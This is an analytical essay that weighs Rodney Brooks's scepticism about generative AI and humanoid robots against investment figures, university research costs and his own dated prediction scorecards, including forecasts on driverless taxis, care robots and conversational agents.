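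Figure had shipped about 150 robots when investors valued it at $39 billion, according to Activant Capital. FANUC, the world's largest maker of industrial robots, was worth about $36 billion, with annual revenue of $5.5 billion and more than a million machines installed. Activant also points out that Figure's valuation exceeded a Goldman Sachs forecast of $38 billion for the whole humanoid market in 2035. That compares the value of a company with one year's sales, so it doesn't by itself show that the price was absurd. But suppose the forecast comes true, Figure wins a quarter of the market, keeps 20% of its sales as profit, and investors pay 20 times yearly profit for it. Then

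value in 2035 = $38 billion × 0.25 × 0.20 × 20 = $38 billion,

so investors would have earned nothing in ten years, despite backing one of the winners.

A venture investor could reply that the price should reflect every possible outcome, not just the most likely one. Leaving aside the years of waiting, a 4% chance that Figure will one day be worth a trillion dollars would justify the price even if the company were worthless in every other case. The valuation is crazy only if the real chance is much lower, which again depends on what the robots will be able to do.

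### What universities can afford

Brooks is right that universities cannot afford to build the leading generative AI models. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's short-term computing alone cost $5 billion in one quarter. That is more than half the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation, which has about $9 billion for nearly every science outside medicine.

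Universities can still train smaller models. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked academics what computers they had, then measured how long training would take on such machines. They found that four chips could reproduce Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 chips for three days. Models of this size are enough for studying how training works but not for building a rival to ChatGPT, since GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Universities can also do good research on models that companies have trained, as several of the experiments on reasoning show.

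Brooks's claim about robots is weaker. He says academics cannot compete because of the cost of recording "thousands of hours" of people handling objects. Suppose each usable hour takes four hours of work at $25 an hour. Then 5,000 hours of recordings would cost

5,000 × 4 × $25 = $500,000,

plus the robots, which a single large research grant could cover. Even the 100,000 hours behind Xiaomi's model would cost about $10 million in wages at that rate. That is too much for most laboratories, but it is a five-hundredth of Anthropic's quarterly bill for short-term computing.

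Universities have also reduced costs by sharing data. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recorded robot movements from 22 kinds of robot, contributed by 21 institutions, including Google DeepMind. A team led from Stanford and Berkeley used 970,000 of the recordings to train *OpenVLA* (2024), a vision-language-action model. Across 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of a Google model about seven times its size. Training took two weeks on 64 chips, or about 21,500 chip-hours, which would cost about $43,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

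All of this was public before May 2025, so "cannot compete" was too strong for robots when Brooks wrote it. However, the shared recordings come mostly from single arms with pincers and seldom include touch. The gap between shared and company data has also grown. DROID, another shared data set, has 350 hours of recordings, less than 1% of what Xiaomi used, and took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect. Brooks argued in September 2025 that companies would probably reach their goals sooner if they spent a fifth as much and gave it all to universities. He has no evidence for the fraction, but one-fifth of the $6.1 billion that F-Prime counts for 2025 would pay for far more recording than these projects have done.

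### What would count as regret

One reasonable test of Brooks's prediction is whether the equipment earns back its cost, with a return, before it wears out. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and forty. For one year's purchases,

yearly cost = servers ÷ their life + buildings ÷ their life + required return × total spent.

If the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, with 65% of it going to servers and networking, as at Google in the third quarter, the first-year cost would be about $165 billion before electricity and staff. That includes $79 billion for servers and networking equipment depreciated over six years, $13 billion for buildings depreciated over 20 years, and $73 billion for a 10% return to investors. If the servers become obsolete in three years, the total rises to about $244 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend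 a trillion dollars in 2027, which would add an even larger cost to that of the 2026 spending.

Revenue is growing fast enough to make repayment conceivable. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Most of its third-quarter revenue came from customers who pay by the amount of text its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). These customers can stop quickly if the product isn't useful to them, so their spending is better evidence of demand than long subscriptions. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) also reports strong growth in cloud sales, but part of that is the same money, because AI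 companies pass much of their revenue on to cloud providers.

Profits are less convincing. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, or about 3% of that quarter's revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. The $16.3 billion matches revenue for the first half of 2026, when the company cannot have spent close to $80 billion on running its business. The net loss presumably comes mostly from accounting changes in the value of its securities, so it is weak evidence of whether customers cover its costs.

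Anthropic has promised to spend about $901 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70.7 billion within twelve months. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. The next twelve months' payments would also exceed a year's revenue at that rate, so the company would need growing sales or money from investors to cover them.

The four large companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over the past year. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The European Central Bank estimates that large technology companies also have more than $4 trillion in commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets. The bank drew parallels with the dot-com and subprime bubbles, but did not conclude that AI is in a bubble.

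Investors who backed Anthropic by May 2025 and kept their stakes have so far made large profits on paper. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, and the market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

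Much of that gain depends on later buyers. Existing shareholders sold only 2.4% of the shares in the offering, for about $2 billion. Companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were to provide a further $26 billion. They sell chips or computing to AI developers, so they can expect some of it back as orders. Investors paid about 26 times annualized third-quarter revenue. Those who bought at the opening price of $111.50 were down 13% by the close that day.

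Customers' returns on AI are also uncertain. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Each company counts equally in that figure, so a few heavy users could still have made very large gains. But if most firms see no benefit in their accounts, they may eventually cut back, while the companies building data centres are counting on them to buy much more.

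Humanoid makers have far less revenue to set against their costs. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) gives figures that Agility Robotics published while preparing a stock listing at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. In its investor materials, Agility assumes that a customer pays roughly $8,500 a month for a Digit robot, compared with about $30 an hour for a human worker. For the customer to break even, the robot would have to work at a person's speed for 283 hours a month, or nearly two eight-hour shifts on each of 21 working days. With one shift a day, it would work only 168 hours and cost the customer about $51 an hour. Agility says it can already run the robot for $10 to $12 an hour, so it has room to lower its price.

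F-Prime lists a dozen prominent robotics closures and bankruptcies in 2025, several of them in agriculture, and describes none of the companies as a humanoid maker. That is weak evidence that humanoid makers are succeeding, because start-ups that have just raised hundreds of millions rarely fail right away. State of AI had predicted that investment in humanoids would fade when the robots proved hard to sell. It now calls that prediction a mistake, because it assumed weak sales would limit funding when investors were willing to pay for the possibility of a breakthrough. If Brooks is right about humanoids, the losses may take years to appear.

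### How investors lose money on a product that works

A technology can be useful to its customers and still lose money for its investors if competition pushes prices down or the investors paid too much. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, is an example. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company's value fell 96%, from $3.56 billion in 2021 to about $140 million in 2025. In 2024, Amazon dropped its plan to buy iRobot, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Its main Chinese manufacturer, to which it owed money, agreed to take it over.

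People were still buying robot cleaners. F-Prime lists two Chinese cleaning-robot companies with yearly revenues of $2.8 billion and $2.5 billion, growing by 19% and 74%. Both had positive margins, and together they were worth more than $12 billion at the end of 2025. iRobot said its existing customers' products would keep working as before. Investors who sold their iRobot shares in 2021 did well, while the buyers lost nearly all the money they put in.

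The same could happen in generative AI even if the models keep improving. AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of June 2026* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models, raised 50 billion yuan that month. Rivals like DeepSeek could force down the price of AI work before American companies have paid for their data centres. Unitree's price cuts on humanoids have already come mostly out of its own margin.

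## Brooks's own forecasts and how they have fared

Brooks gives few figures in the essay and relies heavily on his long experience, so his past forecasts are useful evidence. He has made dozens with dates attached.

*My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), published on 1 January 2018, contains forecasts about cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Brooks promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will have just turned 95.

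Brooks dates his predictions with three labels. "No earlier than 2028" means something will not happen before 2028, "by 2028" means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. Each January he marks the predictions that have come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

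A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the technology arrives before the stated date. Brooks's three tables have 43 rows. Nine include a "by" date, and one gives a year with no label. The other 33 contain only "no earlier than" or "not in my lifetime" predictions, so all of them would have been correct if all progress had stopped in 2018.

The ten "by" dates are a harder test, because delay counts against him. On his own scoring, six came true, two failed and two are still open. But four of the six were about what people would say, such as the technical press reporting on the limits of deep learning by 2018. The other four settled dates concern machines, all in spaceflight, and he got two right. A private company launched people on a suborbital flight by 2018, and an American rocket took people into orbit by 2021. A second company did not take people into orbit by 2022, and weekly tourist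 flights to space will not happen by 2026.

### Four of the predictions

Brooks expected a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, and said that researchers would already have published papers about it. In his January 2024 scorecard, Brooks (2024) judged this forecast correct, because LLMs had become the next big thing in 2023 and the key paper dated from 2017. He admitted to some luck and has never claimed to have foreseen LLMs. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, published weeks after ChatGPT's release, Brooks (2023) had noted that many people were converging on "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, but he doubted that it would last.

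Brooks's date was good, but LLMs are a form of deep learning, not something beyond it. He drew this distinction himself in January 2022, when he wrote that the candidates so far all came out of deep learning and that there was still nothing "completely new". By that standard, the prediction is still open. A fair assessment is that he correctly predicted when the next wave of excitement would come but was wrong about its source.

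Brooks also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He created a new category for it, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking himself too pessimistic. The category covers things that look like what he had said would take much longer, but are not what everyone expected. He put Waymo there because people help the cars remotely and a car may stop half a block from his house.

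This has some basis in what Brooks wrote in January 2019, when he said that a driverless service must have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But Waymo's remote staff only advise the cars, so it is a stretch to say they operate them. The complaint about where the cars stop has more support in his wording, though most people would still say that a passenger who walked the last half block had taken a driverless taxi.

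Brooks weakened his own case in July 2026 by deciding to count services with remote help towards another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big US cities before 2028. The looser definition did not threaten that prediction, because Waymo was nowhere near 50 cities. But under the same definition, his 2032 prediction was about eight years too pessimistic.

By contrast, Brooks judged in January 2026 that his prediction about conversation had been too optimistic. He had expected an agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns, with a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. In January 2024 he accepted that ChatGPT avoided the repeated patterns, but said its only updatable memory was the text of the current conversation.

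That seems too harsh, because 2025 was about right under the original 2018 wording. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a memory in 2024, and from April 2025 it could draw on a user's earlier conversations. The memory is patchy and doesn't change the model's weights, but that wording required only long-term context. Brooks now wants an agent that talks as if it understood people's lives, emotions and expectations, which is a much stricter requirement.

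Brooks also predicted that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In July 2026 he scored this as correct because there had been no reliable demonstration, and he is almost certainly right. The forecast gives only an earliest date for such a robot, and Brooks now thinks the real date is "much, much further away".

Brooks interprets both the taxi prediction and the conversation prediction strictly. This improves his record on the first but hurts it on the second, so he is not simply choosing interpretations that make him look better. Both interpretations make technology look slower than it has been, and his conclusion that he was a little too optimistic overall depends partly on them.

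### Brooks as his own judge

Brooks grades his own predictions to be accountable. The grades are easy to check because he never edits the original predictions and anyone can look up his old comments, including the one from 2022 that undercuts his claim about LLMs. Few commentators on AI leave such a good record. Still, a reader in the Hacker News discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) suggested using a third-party site such as Metaculus, so that Brooks would not be judging himself. Another complained that his bar for driverless cars was so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it.

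Brooks defends his "no earlier than" dates by pointing to the forecasts he was arguing against. Every year he reprints a chart of 20 predictions about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. His dates were therefore informative in 2018, when large companies were promising much faster progress, although it is not hard to forecast better than executives who are promoting their own products.

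A stricter method would attach a probability to each prediction and score it by

penalty = (probability given to the event − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Brooks had given a 10% chance to driverless taxis before 2032 and the same to care robots before 2028. The care robots would cost him 0.01 and the taxis 0.81, so one such miss would cancel the benefit of many safe predictions. He gives no probabilities, so nobody can say how badly the taxis should count against him.

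Brooks defends his "hemming and hawing" by saying that people may be happy with what companies delivered, but the companies had promised something different. Remote staff also reduce the savings from having no driver. His experience with Waymo's rival Cruise gave him a personal reason to be suspicious. After almost forty Cruise rides in 2023, he learned from press reports that staff were helping its cars remotely, by the company's own account 2 to 4% of the time. "I am embarrassed that they fooled me," he wrote. Reporting how much help the cars need would be more informative than arguing about whether they count as driverless.

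In July 2026 Brooks scored seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 early, arguing that the results were already clear. Electric cars, for instance, made up less than 8.5% of US car sales in 2025 and could not plausibly reach 30% in 2026. He closed everything due before 2030, so he did not bias the results by closing only the predictions he was winning. One of the seven, about weekly tourist flights to space, failed. He introduces it as a correct prediction, then says a few paragraphs later that he was too optimistic.

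Brooks made some of his most relevant forecasts outside the tables. In January 2023 he wrote that LLMs "may find a niche", but were not the foundation for generally intelligent systems, and that their novelty would wear off as people struggled to build on them. By his own later account, it was clear within about two months that they were the next big thing. The "niche" forecast was badly wrong, since LLMs have hundreds of millions of users, but whether they can lead to general intelligence is still disputed. He ended the January 2024 scorecard by warning that another AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". Investment in AI has instead kept growing.

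The July 2026 review covers neither statement. Brooks's 2023 list was more accurate about robots. He wrote that no car company would produce a humanoid that changed manufacturing, and so far none has.

### Five predictions for the decade to 2036

Brooks posted five new predictions on social media on 26 March 2025, less than six weeks before the essay. He repeated them in a blog post, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, and they also appear on Robust.AI's website in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026). Two concern the technologies in the essay and come closest to putting dates on its argument.

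| Subject | What Brooks expects by 2036 | What would prove him wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | The successful ones simulate physical systems directly | A general-purpose quantum computer becomes commercially useful |
| Driverless cars | Only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox matter in the US, and the rate of human intervention decides their profits | Another company builds a large US service with nobody in the front seats |
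| Humanoid robots | Deployable dexterity is still "pathetic" beside human hands, and walkers are unsafe near people without new types of mechanical system | A robot on sale handles everyday objects about as well as a worker, or regulators approve a full-size walker of today's design for shared areas |
| Neural computation | Several alternatives to today's artificial neurons, with no clear winner | Leading developers switch to one new design |
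| LLMs | Good products depend on explaining which data led to an output, and companies compete over ways to box models in | Trusted products succeed without such explanations, or buyers still choose mainly by the strength of the model |

Brooks's humanoid prediction needs a measure of dexterity, because he allows that dexterity may "improve markedly" and still be pathetic. One possible test is the match-lighting task from Johansson's laboratory. If a robot on general sale could light a match almost as fast as a person with normal touch, 99 times out of 100, its hands would no longer be pathetic at that task. A fair test would include several other tasks, some of them done out of the robot's sight.

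The condition about new mechanical systems is a bigger loophole. If regulators approve a walking robot with springy legs, Brooks can say that it has a new type of mechanism. He also expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change to include the successful robots, which he thinks will have wheels, various numbers of arms and often two-fingered grippers. Manufacturers could then say that humanoids had succeeded while Brooks said that the humanoids of 2025 had failed, much as he and Waymo's admirers now disagree about driverless cars.

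He has also become more pessimistic about dexterous robot hands. In 2018 he expected them to be generally available between 2030 and 2040. In 2025 he said they were at least eleven years away, which means about 2036 at the earliest.

Agility Robotics, which listed its shares in November 2026, should provide better evidence. In *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, Black (2026) expects the company's quarterly reports to show demand, safety problems and how its robots compare with human workers. Black says the newest robots charge faster and work longer between charges, but their high cost is a hurdle.

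The first half of Brooks's LLM prediction, about explanation, already looks doubtful. His example is that Google's Gemini gives links to sources. A link lets the user check an answer, but it does not identify the training data that produced the answer. Coding assistants, his best example of a successful product, hardly need such an explanation because programmers can test the code. The second half, about boxing models in, has held up better, but it would be hard to get wrong because nearly every AI product has some filter or checker around it.

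### Steam engines and machine learning

Brooks is much more generous to machine learning in his November 2026 essay, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026), where he writes that neural networks and reinforcement learning are having "tremendous success after success". The essay appeared twelve days before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Brooks does not withdraw his earlier claim that LLMs can only predict likely words, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the success he describes.

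Brooks argues that "things work until they don't". Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712. More than fifty years later, a separate condenser made them efficient enough to power factories, and then came steamboats, locomotives and, from about 1838, profitable ocean crossings. The steam turbine of 1884 made it possible to generate electricity on a large scale. But steam lost out to other engines in cars and was unsuitable for aeroplanes. By about 1900 it was no longer the best answer to new problems, although turbines still produce much of the world's electricity. Brooks thinks machine learning may reach the same point. He says nobody knows when, and advises researchers to start work on its successors now.

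This is sensible advice about research, but the analogy gives little reason to expect trouble soon. Brooks says machine learning has an 80-year history. Eighty years after 1712 was 1792, before railways, ocean steamers and the turbine. The analogy fits equally well with most of machine learning's achievements still being to come.

Steam engines were also poorly suited to aircraft because the boiler and water were too heavy for the power they supplied. Brooks identifies no such weakness in machine learning in the November essay. In January 2026 he had suggested one, that the largest models need over a terabyte of storage and so will not fit on a phone or a robot. That could be the equivalent of the boiler's weight, but developers already control robots with much smaller models.

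His prediction about neural computation weakens the warning further. If no clear successor emerges by 2036, and displacing current methods then takes "much much longer", machine learning should remain the leading approach for well over a decade, so an investor who needs a return within ten years has little to fear from a replacement. The history of steam would give Brooks a better warning for investors, because many people who bought shares in the British railway boom of the 1840s lost heavily even though the railways kept running.

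Brooks also argues that "things don't work until they do", because a new technology needs decades of effort before it becomes practical. Unlike a steam engine, AI might shorten those decades by helping to design its successors. The saying also counts against his confidence about robots, because if a technology can fail for decades and then start working, eight years without visible progress is only weak evidence about the next ten.

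A commenter in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, another Hacker News thread, made a similar point about quantum computers. Brooks had noted that by late 2024 they had factored no number longer than 35 bits. The commenter replied that this record will barely increase until error correction works, so it is the wrong measure of current progress.

### Supporters and critics

The May 2025 essay seems to have attracted little detailed criticism. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, mostly introduced Brooks and quoted the essay. His yearly scorecards are better known. In a Los Angeles Times column, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, Hiltzik (2024) welcomed him as someone who would "put it all in perspective" after relentless promises from technology promoters.

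Some influential people share Brooks's doubts about humanoids. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun said in January that no humanoid company knew how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics called the idea that more training data will solve the problem fundamentally flawed. Hurst's view carries extra weight because his company sells humanoids, and it suggests that someone can share Brooks's doubts about data and still think the robots are worth building.

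Critics have complained that Brooks's predictions are too easy and that he underrates LLMs. One reader commenting on Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones* (2023) wrote that anyone who understood computers could have made the predictions. Another said that ruling out 50 of 100 opportunities was not much use, and asked which four would pay off. Brooks's "no earlier than" dates don't identify which opportunities will succeed, though in 2018 they could have saved an investor in driverless cars a lot of money.

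A third reader, JoshuaZ, told another commenter that LLMs would have a much larger impact than that commenter imagined. JoshuaZ wrote that LLMs were terrible at arithmetic, but that researchers were already working on training them with proof checkers such as Lean, and that mathematicians would benefit. He made the comment in January 2023, the same month Brooks predicted that LLMs might find a niche.
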